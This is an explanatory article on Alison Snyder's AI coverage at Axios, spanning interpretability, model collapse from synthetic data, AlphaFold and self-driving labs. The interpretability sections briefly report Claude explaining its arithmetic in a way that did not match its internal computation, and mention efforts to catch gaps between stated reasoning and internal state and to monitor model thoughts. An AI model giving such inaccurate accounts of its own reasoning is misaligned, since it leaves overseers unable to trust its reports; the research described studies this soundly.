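# Alison Snyder's reporting on artificial intelligence at Axios

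## Who is Alison Snyder, and what did she publish about AI?

Alison Snyder is a science journalist. As a managing editor at the American news company Axios, she wrote its weekly science newsletter, Axios Science. The newsletter ran for about seven and a half years and closed on 5 September 2024. It covered all of science, from insect-borne disease to distant planets, and artificial intelligence became a recurring subject. Snyder wrote about how AI models work, what researchers do with them, how they affect human judgment and what harm they might do.

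Snyder reported on AI by interviewing researchers, reading their papers and condensing both for a general audience. Most of the opinions in her pieces are those of the people she interviewed, and her colleagues wrote some of the pieces in her newsletter. Readers looking for her own views on AI safety (the effort to keep AI systems from doing harm, whether through everyday failures or through catastrophe) therefore need to separate them from the views of her sources and colleagues.

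Snyder studied chemical engineering at MIT as an undergraduate and has two master's degrees, one in journalism from New York University and one in botany from New Zealand's University of Canterbury, according to her speaker biography, Aspen Ideas' *Alison Snyder*. Before Axios, she was an executive producer at The Washington Post, where she oversaw the editorial team of Washington Post Live, the newspaper's events arm. She also wrote for Scientific American, The Scientist, The Lancet and The Daily Beast. SXSW's *Alison Snyder*, the Austin festival's 2025 biography of her, describes her as a "scientist-turned-journalist" who oversaw science, health and world coverage. She covered AI as one of many beats while also editing other people's work.

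It is unclear whether Snyder still works at Axios. Her author page, Axios' *Alison Snyder*, still listed her as managing editor in June 2026, but the biography was plainly out of date, since it also credited her, in the present tense, with a newsletter that had closed 21 months earlier. The latest firm evidence of her reporting there is two stories on the page, from 16 and 18 May 2025, about President Trump's AI deals with Gulf states.

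### The newsletter and its several authors

In the farewell edition of Axios Science, sent on 5 September 2024, Snyder wrote that the newsletter had run for 7.5 years (Axios, 2024). That would put its start in early 2017, within months of Axios' own launch and more than five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. She listed "the breakout of generative AI" (AI that produces text, images or other material) among the events of the newsletter's lifetime, along with a pandemic and growing competition between countries over science and technology.

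The late editions were roughly 1,400 to 1,700 words long, which Axios estimated would take five to six and a half minutes to read. Each opened with its main story under the heading "1 big thing", followed by one or two shorter news items, links to other outlets' science stories, and a curiosity under the heading "Something wondrous". The last "Something wondrous" item described a food dye that makes the skin of a living mouse temporarily transparent.

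AI was one of several lead topics. Two of the last five editions on Snyder's author page have AI in their titles. One of them, which Axios (2024) published on 22 August, led with researchers' attempts to see inside AI models. The other three titles refer to DNA data, insect-borne illness and Snyder's farewell. In the farewell, she listed nine subjects she planned to keep watching. AI came first and also appeared in her entries on national science ambitions, biology and how scientists work.

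Snyder's name is on the newsletter, but colleagues wrote some of it. Andrew Freedman, who covered weather and climate, "authored this newsletter for more than a year", Snyder wrote in her farewell, without giving dates. She also thanked Eileen Drage O'Reilly for contributions over the years, and the Axios author page *Eileen Drage O'Reilly* lists the edition of 25 August 2022, on virus risk, as O'Reilly's.

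Credit could also vary within a single edition. On 29 August, Snyder credited the lead story, on diseases carried by mosquitoes and ticks, to Tina Reed and herself ("Axios' Tina Reed and I write") (Axios, 2024). Freedman reported the next item, on Canadian wildfires. Snyder named no colleague for the items after that, on free-floating planets and moths.

One AI story in the farewell edition is credited to Freedman in its opening words, but it is especially easy to mistake for Snyder's because it appears directly below her list of things to watch. The story is about a new computer that NOAA, the US weather agency, was buying with a $100 million investment, partly to develop AI forecasting.

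An unsigned item in an edition that Axios credits to Snyder is probably her work, because the newsletter normally named a colleague at the start of any item that colleague wrote. This inference doesn't hold for stories that survive only as separate web pages without a byline, or for unsigned items from the undated period when Freedman was in charge.

### How an Axios Science story explains AI

Axios calls its house style Smart Brevity. Writers break a story into very short paragraphs and bullet points and introduce them with stock labels such as "Why it matters", "How it works", "Yes, but" and "The bottom line". Readers in a hurry can skip to the label that interests them.

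*Large language models learn to speak biology* (Axios, November 2023) describes the attempt to do with DNA and proteins what AI developers have done with human language. It relies on the idea of a large language model, an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce language. The story also ran in an edition of the Axios Science newsletter. Its web version has no byline, so it is evidence of the newsletter's format but not of Snyder's own prose.

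Such a model is "essentially a next-word predictor", as Sofia Serrano, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, put it in UW News' *UW researchers answer common questions about language models like ChatGPT* (2024). Developers begin by cutting text into tokens, which can be characters, whole words or parts of words. Given a run of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next:

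P(next token | all the tokens so far)

After "fill the kettle and make some", the model should give the token "tea" a high probability and "gravel" almost none. An untrained model has no such preference. During training, a program compares the model's prediction with the token that came next in the text, then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the many numbers that determine its output, to make the right token more probable. The program repeats this across an enormous amount of text. To write something new, the model picks a probable token, adds it to the text and predicts again from the longer text.

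Bilinski, Goldwasser and Ali (2026) explain language models to health researchers as an extension of ordinary regression, the statistical method of fitting a line to data. A statistician who predicts blood pressure from age and weight chooses numbers that make the predictions match known cases. Training a language model also involves choosing such numbers, but there are vastly more of them and the formula for combining them is far more complicated.

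In the biology story, "Why it matters" comes right after the opening sentence and describes the possible benefits, which are new medicines and cells that engineers could redesign to make fuels or materials. "Background" covers the older approaches of designing proteins with computational help or searching nature for useful compounds. Kyunghyun Cho, a computer scientist at New York University and the biotechnology company Genentech, gives the reason for seeking another approach, which is that the easy finds eventually run out.

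Most of the explanation is under "How it works." English has around 500,000 words made from 26 letters. DNA has four chemical letters, which cells read in groups of three called codons. The codons correspond to 20 amino acids, which cells string together into proteins. Scientists know of more than 200 million proteins, and many orders of magnitude more are possible in theory. A model that learned the patterns in this "language" might help scientists search the possible proteins that remain unexplored.

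The "What's happening" section then describes the difficulties. Researchers have to decide how to cut DNA into tokens when it has no spaces between words. Genes can influence one another across long stretches of the sequence, so a model has to take in a wide span while still detecting single-letter mutations. A cell that starts reading at a different letter can produce a different protein. "Where it stands" lists a few companies and one model, HyenaDNA from Stanford University.

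The counterpoint, labeled "Yes, but", is a single sentence in which Vaneet Aggarwal of Purdue University raises the concern that the training data may be biased by where the samples came from. "What's next" and "The bottom line" return to Cho, who points out that a model's proposed molecule is only a candidate. Cho thinks that language models for human text speed up things people already know how to do, but that in biology nobody knows the right answer beforehand, so "the burden of validation is ... enormous".

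Cho's objection is the most serious one in the story, but it appears at the end under a neutral heading rather than under "Yes, but". The technical obstacles, which could make the whole approach fail, are under "What's happening". Counting "Yes, but" labels would therefore be a poor way to measure how sceptical an Axios story is.

The "Yes, but" label also serves different purposes. In the insect story of 29 August 2024, it introduces travel and globalization as causes of the diseases' spread, alongside a warming climate. In the same edition's planet story, it qualifies the finding, because the astronomers would have to examine other star clusters before they could be sure of it. The newsletter uses the label often, but not in every story. The wildfire and moth items in that edition don't have it, and neither does anything in the farewell edition.

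The format mostly drops the material a reader would need to weigh one claim against another. The story includes no performance figures for HyenaDNA. It mentions Aggarwal's worry about bias without an example of a biased dataset or an estimate of how far the bias would distort a design. Joshua Dunn of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks is "extremely optimistic" that language models will work out parts of the genetic code, while Cho stresses how hard it will be to check the results. These positions are compatible, but the story doesn't include either person's response to the other's view, so it is hard to tell whether they disagree.

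This makes it harder to infer a reporter's views from her stories. A writer with a "Yes, but" section to fill will look for an objection whether or not she finds it persuasive, and will write an upbeat "Why it matters" for a technology she privately doubts. Better evidence of Snyder's views comes from the statements she didn't attribute to anyone and the subjects she chose to return to.

### Interviews on stage

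Snyder also interviewed people about AI in public, at events that Axios organises around large conferences. Two of these are well documented, though Axios' written accounts give the guests' answers but not her questions. Aspen Ideas also lists two earlier sessions of hers, one on technology through human history and one on mental health, but gives no guests or dates for either.

On 15 January 2024, during the World Economic Forum in Davos, Snyder and the Axios podcast host Niala Boodhoo interviewed Arati Prabhakar, then director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Peter Herweck, then chief executive of the industrial company Schneider Electric, about how to reduce bias and misinformation in AI tools. Axios did not specify which journalist interviewed which guest. According to Axios (2024), Prabhakar said that AI is a "socio-technical system" and has to be understood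 as one, because people choose which models to build, which data to train them on and what to use them for. Herweck talked about security, where the weakest point is usually a person, and wanted companies to train their staff, starting near the top. Both answers focused on the people around the software, and neither included a method for making a model less biased.

The other event took place at SXSW in Austin on 9 March 2025. Snyder and her colleague Erica Pandey interviewed three guests between them: Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota; Sarah Bird, who was in charge of responsible AI products at Microsoft; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Toner was one of the leaders of the failed effort to oust Sam Altman from OpenAI, and later in 2025 became CSET's interim executive director, according to Axios' *Helen Toner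 on the AI risk "you could not really talk about"* (2025). Snyder interviewed Toner. CSET's *Axios House SXSW* (2025) lists their subject as the effects of unregulated advanced AI and the need for guardrails, and links to a video of the full interview.

*"AI is here to stay" and it can make lives better* (2025), Axios' unsigned account of the event, gives Toner's main answer. Toner thought two familiar forecasts, sudden chaos and hardly any change at all, were both unlikely. Toner expected something in between, "very, very radical change" spread over five, ten or fifteen years, and found the length of that period hopeful because it leaves time to act. The article ends with experts hoping to balance risk against benefit, which is much blander than what Toner said.

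The other two guests were more upbeat. Bird said Microsoft has AI pose as a hostile user and attack the company's own systems, which allows testing on a scale that was impossible before. Rounds thought that with the right investments AI could "probably cure cancer in the next five years". Axios' photograph shows Rounds on stage with Pandey, but the article doesn't name the person who spoke with Bird.

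The starkest warning of the day came from the event's sponsor, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI. In the institute's own segment, its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, argued that artificial general intelligence, AI able to match people across most mental work, would be "a competitor" to humanity and not a tool. Axios marked the segment as sponsored content, so his argument is not evidence of what Snyder asked or thought.

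## How did she explain the workings and limits of AI models?

Snyder explained what goes on inside a language model most fully in Axios' *Shedding light on AI's black box* (2024), the lead story of her 22 August newsletter. The story covers interpretability, the attempt to find out what happens inside a model between its input and its output. Marissa Connor, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, said this matters in practice because anyone who relies on a model for something like a medical diagnosis needs to know why it produced that answer.

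Snyder introduced the "black box" by contrasting AI models with ordinary computer programs, which follow rules and return the same output every time. Generative models find patterns in data and can give different answers to the same input. This contrast conflates varied output with being hard to understand. The answers vary because, in the last step, software picks at random among the probable next tokens. A developer can switch that randomness off, but the model would be just as hard to understand, because its behavior depends on billions of parameters that no programmer wrote. In *AI creators race to understand their creation*, Axios co-founders VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote a clearer explanation from Alex Mallen of the safety group Redwood Research, who compares making a model to growing something.

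### Taking a model's activity apart

The researchers in Snyder's story looked for features, which she described as combinations of artificial neurons that correspond to places, people, objects and concepts. Anthropic mapped one layer of its Claude Sonnet model and found features for Albert Einstein and for "inner conflict". The inner conflict feature was near features for relationship breakups, conflicting allegiances and catch-22s. When the researchers altered features, the model's answers changed. OpenAI examined a layer near the end of GPT-4 and reported 16 million features.

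Both companies used a sparse autoencoder, though Snyder didn't name it. It is a second neural network that researchers train on recordings of the AI model's activity. A single neuron may respond to several unrelated ideas, so researchers use the autoencoder to look for patterns across many neurons.

Let x be the list of numbers that one layer produces as the model reads one token. The autoencoder rewrites it as

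x ≈ b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Here b is a fixed baseline, each dᵢ is a fixed pattern of activity (the feature), and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is present at that moment. Training adjusts the patterns, the baseline and the rule for computing the strengths so as to make this quantity small:

‖x − (b + Σ fᵢdᵢ)‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, the difference between the real activity and the rewritten version. The second is a penalty for every feature in use, which pushes nearly all the strengths to zero. The number λ sets the size of the penalty. If λ is too low, the autoencoder copies the activity by mixing thousands of features at once, and none of them means much to a person. If λ is too high, the rewritten version loses information the model was using. OpenAI replaced the penalty with a simpler rule that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features for each token.

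Researchers then read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and name the feature after what those passages seem to have in common, such as "inner conflict."

To test whether a feature affects a model's answers, researchers change the feature's strength and let the model continue running. Setting feature j to a new value c changes x to x + (c − fⱼ)dⱼ. Suppose a model gives "tea" a score of 3 and "coffee" a score of 2. Models convert scores to probabilities by exponentiating them, so tea gets 73% and coffee 27%. If each unit of an "espresso bar" feature adds 1 to coffee's score only, raising the feature from 0 to 3 lifts that score to 5 and coffee's probability to 88%. In a real model, the altered activity passes through further layers, so researchers have to run the model to see the effect. In Anthropic's best-known example, researchers turned up a feature for the Golden Gate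 Bridge far beyond its normal range, and Claude, when asked about its own physical form, claimed to be the bridge.

OpenAI chose 16 million as the size of its autoencoder, but Snyder's summary makes features sound like a fixed set of objects in the network. A larger autoencoder would have produced more features, some of them finer divisions of the same idea. Gemma Scope, the Google DeepMind tool that Snyder presented as the latest advance, covers every layer in a version of the company's Gemma model. Its 30 million features are the total from many separately trained autoencoders, so the same concept can be counted more than once.

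She was careful to report the main limits, though. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged in their papers that the work was at an early stage, especially for AI safety. Each studied part of a very large model and captured only a fraction of its concepts.

Snyder ended with Peter Lee, the president of Microsoft Research, who compared the problem to other sciences with an "inexplicable middle". In biology, researchers understand the chemistry of DNA and can describe how animals behave, but much of what connects the two is still unclear. The analogy fits the missing explanation, but AI researchers have far better access to what they study. They can read and change any number in a model, while a biologist can't record every molecule in a cell and then rerun the cell with one molecule changed. AI researchers' main difficulty is working out what the numbers mean.

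### What the method has been good for

The record since 2024 is mixed. Snyder had raised the possibility of using features to steer a model's behavior. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues at Stanford tested this in *AxBench* (2025) and found that giving the model instructions in a prompt steered it better than sparse autoencoders did. In March 2025 DeepMind's interpretability team reported that a plain linear classifier detected harmful requests from a model's internal activity better than one built on autoencoder features. The team decided to put less work into sparse autoencoders.

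Researchers have had more success in tracing how a model arrives at a particular answer. Using a tool related to the sparse autoencoder, Anthropic found that Claude's explanation of its own arithmetic didn't match its inner workings, which Scientific American's *Can a Chatbot be Conscious?* also reports. When Claude added 36 and 59, some features estimated the sum while others worked out the last digit. But Claude's explanation described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. This is good evidence for Connor's view, in Snyder's story, that inputs and outputs alone are not enough to understand a model.

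Such mismatches are now a main target of the field. DeepMind released a larger open set of interpretability tools in December 2025, and VandeHei and Allen quote its aim of finding "discrepancies between a model's communicated reasoning and its internal state". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that auditing models was becoming really hard and would need new techniques, possibly based on interpretability. So the method Snyder described has been disappointing for steering models, but demand for ways to look inside them has grown.

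### Training models on the output of models

A month before the black box story, Axios' *AI's brain on AI* (2024), the newsletter's lead story of 25 July, covered synthetic data, which is training data that a model or simulation produces. Snyder probably wrote it. The edition has no byline, but it appeared two weeks before the earliest edition on the short list on her author page. It also recommends a story by Andrew Freedman, who ran the newsletter for a time, in the same way as it recommends stories by outsiders, which suggests that he didn't write the edition.

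Developers turn to synthetic data because their models need more and more text, while good human writing is expensive and websites increasingly restrict its use. Training on synthetic data risks model collapse. In a study published in Nature the day before Snyder's story, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on Wikipedia text, then fine-tuned each new model on text generated by the last. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced text about jackrabbits.

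Axios reports the researchers' explanation that the model loses information about whatever is rare in its training data, and errors build up. A much simpler model shows why. It starts with a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a variance of 1. Each round draws 100 samples from the current curve and fits a new normal distribution by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those samples most probable. The next round draws its samples from the fitted curve.

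The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. Samples always lie a little closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the estimate comes out too small, on average by a factor of 99/100. After t generations,

expected variance = 0.99ᵗ

That leaves, on average, 90% of the variance after 10 generations and 37% after 100. A few runs with unusually high variance pull the average up, and a typical run keeps only about 13% after 100 generations. The center of the curve also drifts, usually by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation.

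Rare cases are affected most. The original curve produces a value at least three standard deviations from the center about once in 370 draws. With 37% of the variance left, and ignoring the drift, a value that far out appears about once in 1.4 million draws. Shumailov told Axios that the equivalent losses in real data would affect groups of people and languages that seldom appear in it. In another paper, Shumailov and other researchers found that repeated training on synthetic data could make models less fair even when the original data was unbiased.

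How much this matters depends on whether anyone would train a model this way. Axios called the scenario "extreme yet valid, given the state of the web", which is generous. Machine-written pages are spreading, but the older human writing is still there, and developers can keep copies of it. Axios reported the key finding under the label "The intrigue": performance didn't suffer when the researchers kept 10% of the original data. The Nature paper reported a minor decline.

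The bell curve behaves similarly. If ten of the 100 samples in each generation are fresh draws from the original distribution, the expected variance levels off at about 95% of its original value.

Other research supports both the reassurance and some of the worry. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues had already shown in April 2024 that errors stay within a fixed limit if each generation's synthetic data is added to the real data instead of replacing it. That October, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues found a subtler problem. In a simplified mathematical setting, even a small, constant share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. So keeping the real data prevents the slide into gibberish, but extra synthetic text may still help less than its volume suggests. In practice, though, developers often can't tell which data is real, as Shumailov pointed out in the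 Axios story.

The story gives about as much space to the benefits of synthetic data. A team at Cohere for AI, the nonprofit research lab of the company Cohere, deliberately chose AI-generated examples and cut a model's toxic responses by up to 40%. Shumailov's group also used curated data to make models fairer. Sara Hooker, who led the Cohere lab, thought two large questions were still open: whether synthetic data can represent the breadth of human experience, and whether it can produce a model better than the best existing one.

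The next item in the same edition is somewhat relevant to Hooker's second question. Two DeepMind systems had solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. The geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, had trained on synthetic data because so little human data existed. For the other system, AlphaProof, a version of Google's Gemini model translated problems from English into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof. AlphaProof then generated possible solutions, kept the ones that passed the check and learned from them.

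The Wikipedia experiment lacked that check, so every error went into the next round of training. A model can improve by training on its own output when a reliable check removes the mistakes. Mathematics has such a check, and AI systems have since moved from school competitions to research problems. Nobody has an equivalent check for whether generated text represents a minority language well, so this success does little to answer Hooker's first question.

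### Does general intelligence need a body?

Only one separate piece on general intelligence is confirmed as Snyder's, and it appeared in another newsletter, Axios AI+, on 15 March 2024. *AI's mind-body problem* (Snyder, 2024) described a disagreement over how to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI and others were betting on larger language models with more data and computing power. Some researchers thought AI would also need "embodied cognition", the knowledge that animals gain by moving through the world.

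A group of prominent researchers had proposed an "embodied Turing test", which would shift attention from language and games to abilities that all animals share. They argued that these abilities evolved over 500 million years, while language and abstract reasoning are recent and mostly human. Jochen Triesch of the Frankfurt Institute for Advanced Studies made the related point that most AI systems passively absorb large datasets, whereas animals learn by acting and seeing what happens. He thought most of the machine learning community was missing this entirely.

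Snyder's main example was a virtual fruit fly from DeepMind and the Janelia Research Campus, an American biology institute. The researchers combined a model of the fly's skeleton, a simulation of forces such as gravity and air flow, and a neural network trained on the behavior of flies. They adjusted the virtual fly until it walked and flew like real ones. Triesch's group had built MIMo, a virtual 18-month-old child with two-eyed vision, five-fingered hands and touch-sensitive skin over its whole body. MIMo is less detailed than the fly, which makes it much faster to simulate.

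Neither project shows that intelligence needs a body. The fly's network learned from examples of fly behavior, so it too depended on a dataset, and copying a fly's gait is far from general intelligence. MIMo is closer to a test of Triesch's idea, but Snyder described how it was built without giving any results. Janelia's Srinivas Turaga had the more modest aim of using the fly to understand how the body mediates between the brain and the world. In her "Reality check" section, Snyder was rightly cautious about whether any of this could help machines act in the physical world. That was an open question, and Aran Nayebi of MIT called it "the hardest problem yet" in AI.

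The debate has since moved toward world models, AI systems that learn to simulate how their surroundings behave. Axios' *World models move beyond language* (2025) reported that several prominent researchers were working on them, including Fei-Fei Li, whose company World Labs had released its first commercial product. In Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models*, the computer vision researcher Angjoo Kanazawa argues that AGI is impossible until a model can update its understanding from a continuous stream of input. Her argument shares Triesch's complaint about passive learning but does not strictly require a body, since a stream of video might be enough.

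### The "massive gaps" of September 2024

In the farewell edition, Axios' *What to watch in science* (2024), Snyder wrote that AI was undoubtedly advancing but that there were "massive gaps" between current systems and a human-like artificial intelligence. She wrote that filling them would take some combination of better algorithms, computing power and theory. She didn't attribute this view to anyone else, which makes it one of the few clear judgments on AI in her own voice.

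This was reasonable to write in September 2024, six weeks after DeepMind's systems had needed up to three days for some school olympiad problems. It would be hard to write now, because by late 2026 models were solving research-level mathematics and doing long software jobs on their own. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that September, its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could qualify as AGI, according to VandeHei and Allen. Brockman was promoting a product, but other developers were making similar claims. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported in August that industry leaders believed the "singularity", when machines begin to accelerate their own development, had arrived.

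They didn't all agree. In May, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, still placed AGI in the future, though perhaps less than four years away, according to Axios' *Demis Hassabis pushes AGI urgency* (2026). They disagreed partly because people use one word for an uneven set of abilities. Jack Lindsey, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, told Axios that models were already smarter than humans in some cases and "nowhere close" in others. On that view, only some of the gaps Snyder described have closed, and her phrase "human-like" doesn't make clear which ones she meant. Her list of remedies is too broad to help, because almost any advance in AI would count as better algorithms, more computing power or better theory.

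She also wrote that there were "big questions" about how AI systems work and how to judge whether people can trust them with important decisions. This point has held up better than her previous one. Two years later, on the call with reporters about Astra, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the thoughts of AI models would keep getting harder to monitor.

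## What did she report about AI in research and its effect on human judgment?

Scientists can often decide whether to trust an AI model's answer by testing it in a laboratory. Snyder reported on such work for years. In September 2022 her Axios newsletter led with a story about plant breeders using AI to learn how crops tolerate drought and heat. Her fullest account of a single scientific tool is about AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

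### AlphaFold

A protein's chain of amino acids folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Finding that shape by experiment is slow and expensive. Scientists had done so for only about 180,000 proteins before DeepMind unveiled AlphaFold 2 in 2020. There are now predicted structures for more than 240 million, according to Fortune (2025).

The newsletter of 9 May 2024 led with AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and smaller molecules. Axios credited no colleague with the story, so Snyder probably wrote it. She had interviewed DeepMind's Demis Hassabis a year earlier in *New AI territory* (Snyder, 2023). That day's Axios AI+, presented by a colleague named Ryan, ran a shorter version (Axios, 2024). It left out the accuracy figures, the limits on access and a caution from DeepMind's John Jumper, who said of the problems AlphaFold tackles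 that "we wouldn't consider them solved".

AlphaFold 3 uses diffusion, a technique familiar from image generators. Snyder described it as taking a cloud of atoms and refining it step by step. To train the network, DeepMind shifted the atoms of known structures at random and had the network recover their original positions. To predict a new structure, the network starts from a random cloud. At each step it estimates the finished structure, D, from the current positions, x, and moves the atoms to

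x′ = D + (σ′/σ)(x − D)

Here σ is the current noise level and σ′ is the next, lower one. If the noise level halves, every atom moves halfway to its estimated place. The network then makes a fresh estimate and repeats the process until almost no noise is left. (AlphaFold 3 also adds a little new noise at each step, which the formula leaves out.)

This procedure always gives every atom a definite position, even in the flexible parts of a protein that have no single shape. Snyder reported that in those parts the model can produce a plausible-looking structure that couldn't exist. Jumper said that AlphaFold 3 assigns low confidence to such results and that his team had reduced the problem with extra training data. Synthetic data helped here, since much of the extra data came from an earlier AlphaFold, which drew flexible regions as loose loops.

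Snyder gave the accuracy of DeepMind's predictions as 40% to 80%, depending on the interaction. That range mixes different measures. For drug-like molecules, DeepMind counted a prediction as a success if it placed the molecule within about two ten-billionths of a meter of its true position, and roughly three-quarters met that standard. For proteins bound to RNA, DeepMind reported an average similarity score, so a figure of 40% doesn't always mean that four in ten predictions were right.

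Later evidence has supported Jumper's caution. In 2025, Peter Škrinjar and colleagues tested AlphaFold 3 and similar models on about 2,600 pairs of proteins and small molecules published after the models' training data ended. The models did well on pairs that resembled their training examples and much worse on unfamiliar ones, which are often the ones a drug designer cares about. A month after Snyder's story, *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn’t End It* explained that AlphaFold also can't simulate how a protein changes over time or behaves inside a cell.

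Snyder reported that DeepMind restricted what researchers could model on its server, and that some scientists thought this would limit the tool's impact. Access eased within months. Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life’s molecules* (2024) records that the company released the code and the trained model for academic use in November 2024. The hoped-for medicines will take longer. Axios' *Friday's science stories* (2025) reported that no drug discovered exclusively by AI had reached the market by November 2025, though AlphaFold 3 was then only 18 months old and drug development commonly takes a decade.

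An earlier Axios article, *AI accelerates solving some of biology's longtime cellular mysteries* (July 2021), has no byline, and nothing else connects it to Snyder. It reported that AlphaFold 2 gave a good prediction about 95% of the time, but that only 36% of its 350,000 protein models had "high confidence". The 36% figure looks like a misreading, because DeepMind's paper on human proteins gave it as the share of amino acids, not whole proteins, that the system had placed with very high confidence.

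The same article predicted that AI would move on to interpreting rare genetic mutations, which it has since done. In September 2026, Fortune reported that DeepMind had published predictions for all 9 billion possible single-letter changes to the human genome.

### Self-driving labs

People who use AlphaFold still run the experiments themselves. Self-driving labs automate that work too, and Snyder made them her lead story on 8 August 2024. In these labs, software picks an experiment, robots carry it out, and the software learns from the result before picking the next one.

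Snyder didn't explain how the software chooses. A common method gives every possible recipe x a score:

score(x) = μ(x) + κσ(x)

Here μ is the predicted result, σ is the uncertainty in that prediction, and κ sets how much weight the uncertainty gets. Suppose the model predicts a 70% yield for recipe A, give or take 2 points, and 60% for recipe B, give or take 10. With κ = 2, A scores 74 and B scores 80, so the lab tries B. If B yields only 58%, the uncertainty about B and similar recipes shrinks, their scores fall, and the lab turns to A. The lab thus tests both promising recipes and ones it knows little about.

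The argument for these labs was speed. According to Axios, taking a new material from discovery to high-volume manufacturing requires an average of 20 years and $100 million. Milad Abolhasani of North Carolina State University, who works on the technology, told Snyder that self-driving labs could make the process 100 to 1,000 times faster, cutting the time from more than ten years to a few months and the cost to under $1 million.

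Faster experiments would shorten the 20 years by less than the story suggests. The 20 years start after the material has been discovered, and much of that time goes to scaling up production, building factories and convincing customers that the material is safe and durable. If experiments take ten of those years, even a 1,000-fold speed-up leaves the other ten unchanged. The evidence in the story is also weaker than the forecast. Abolhasani's group had learned more about a set of chemical reactions in five days than researchers typically do in six months, a gain of about 36 times on one well-suited task.

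Snyder wrote that the labs were "still not sufficiently reliable, reproducible or widely available". Most were custom-built and ran experiments that were fairly easy to automate. They struggled with harsh conditions and multistep reactions, and they had no standard hardware or software.

Snyder's clearest example of unreliability is a parenthetical note that other researchers had questioned a result from the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which, working with DeepMind, had reported making more than 40 new materials. Leslie Schoop of Princeton, Robert Palgrave of University College London and their colleagues re-examined the data and concluded that none of the materials was new. They found that the lab's software often did a poor job of identifying its products from X-ray patterns. Many of the supposedly new compounds were predicted to have their elements in an ordered arrangement,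 but the powder the lab made was probably a known material with the same elements mixed at random. An automated lab that misidentifies its products will also use those errors to guide later experiments, so this fault matters more than a slow robot arm would.

Snyder opened by calling the labs the next AI asset that countries were pursuing "in hopes of gaining an economic and security edge". The story supports the economic claim. Canada was putting $200 million into a program led by the University of Toronto, Britain was funding a lab run by the University of Liverpool and Unilever, and several US agencies wanted an American consortium. The story gives no example of a security benefit, and the two rivals it names are close US allies.

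Later policy was in line with this framing, though. In November 2025, President Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, a federal program for AI in science. The order required the Department of Energy to review its robotic labs and their capacity for AI-directed experiments.

By 2026 such labs were running large campaigns on narrow problems. That February, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for Ginkgo's automated lab and cut the cost of making a protein outside living cells by 40%. The work took six rounds and more than 36,000 reaction mixtures, and people still prepared and loaded the materials. This is much closer to Snyder's "easy to automate" category than to the multi-step work that Abolhasani called "real chemistry". In *Thinking & Doing Science in the Age of AI*, Noble (2026) expects most AI in science to be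 assistants built for one field for the foreseeable future, but acknowledges early systems that automate the whole process of discovery. Better AI models will help with planning, but a lab's pace also depends on pumps, powders and reaction times.

### Reproducibility and credit

Alison Noble, the Oxford biomedical engineer who wrote that essay, had raised a broader worry in November 2024 at a London forum held by DeepMind and the Royal Society. "We're moving so fast, we've got to be careful," she said, urging researchers to return to basics such as being able to reproduce results. Axios' *AI's scientific path to trust* (2024), which quotes her, also reports fears of a "reproducibility crisis" among scientists who use AI tools without understanding their limits. Axios (2024) ran a shorter version in Axios AI+. Neither version has a byline, so the coverage can't be credited to Snyder, but she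 had raised the same doubt about reproducibility in self-driving labs three months earlier.

Data leakage is a common cause of such failures. Researchers test a model on data they kept out of its training, because a model can do well on familiar cases by memorizing them. Leakage happens when information from the test data gets into the training anyway. The same patient may appear in both sets, or a model that predicts an illness may receive a record of the drug that doctors prescribe for it.

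It can also happen less visibly. In their textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman imagine 50 patients, half of them ill, with 5,000 measurements per patient that are pure noise, so no model can predict the illness better than chance. A researcher picks the 100 measurements that best match the illness across all 50 patients, and only then splits the patients into training and test groups. With so many measurements to pick from, each of those 100 has a correlation of about 0.33 or more with the illness by chance alone. The match holds in the test patients too, because their data was used to choose the measurements. In their simulation, the apparent error rate was 3%, while the true rate was 50%.

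The fix is to split the data first and choose the measurements using only the training group. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton found in 2023 that earlier reviews had identified leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. When they corrected the leakage in studies that predicted civil wars, the complex models did no better than decades-old statistical methods.

Noble says reviewers miss such errors because they usually can't rerun a model and have to rely on the authors' description of it, and because few journals require much more than an accuracy figure. Opaque models also make it easier for researchers to accept a wrong answer that matches their hypothesis. Noble recommends reporting checklists, which some fields have begun to adopt. A checklist can make authors describe how they split their data, but it can't show whether they did it properly. A blind test is a stronger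 check. AlphaFold 2 succeeded in a contest where entrants had to predict structures that nobody had yet published, so the answers couldn't have been in its training data.

A newsletter item in Snyder (2023), *An algorithm's advice*, described another contest with a good built-in check, a $1 million competition to use X-ray scans and machine learning to read papyrus scrolls that Mount Vesuvius buried in AD 79. The goal was to read four passages by the end of the year. A team of three students succeeded, and the organizers announced in February 2024 that the team had recovered more than 2,000 characters of Greek philosophy. The models detected tiny spots of ink and had no information about Greek letters, so they couldn't simply fill in likely words. Other teams' models independently found much of the same text.

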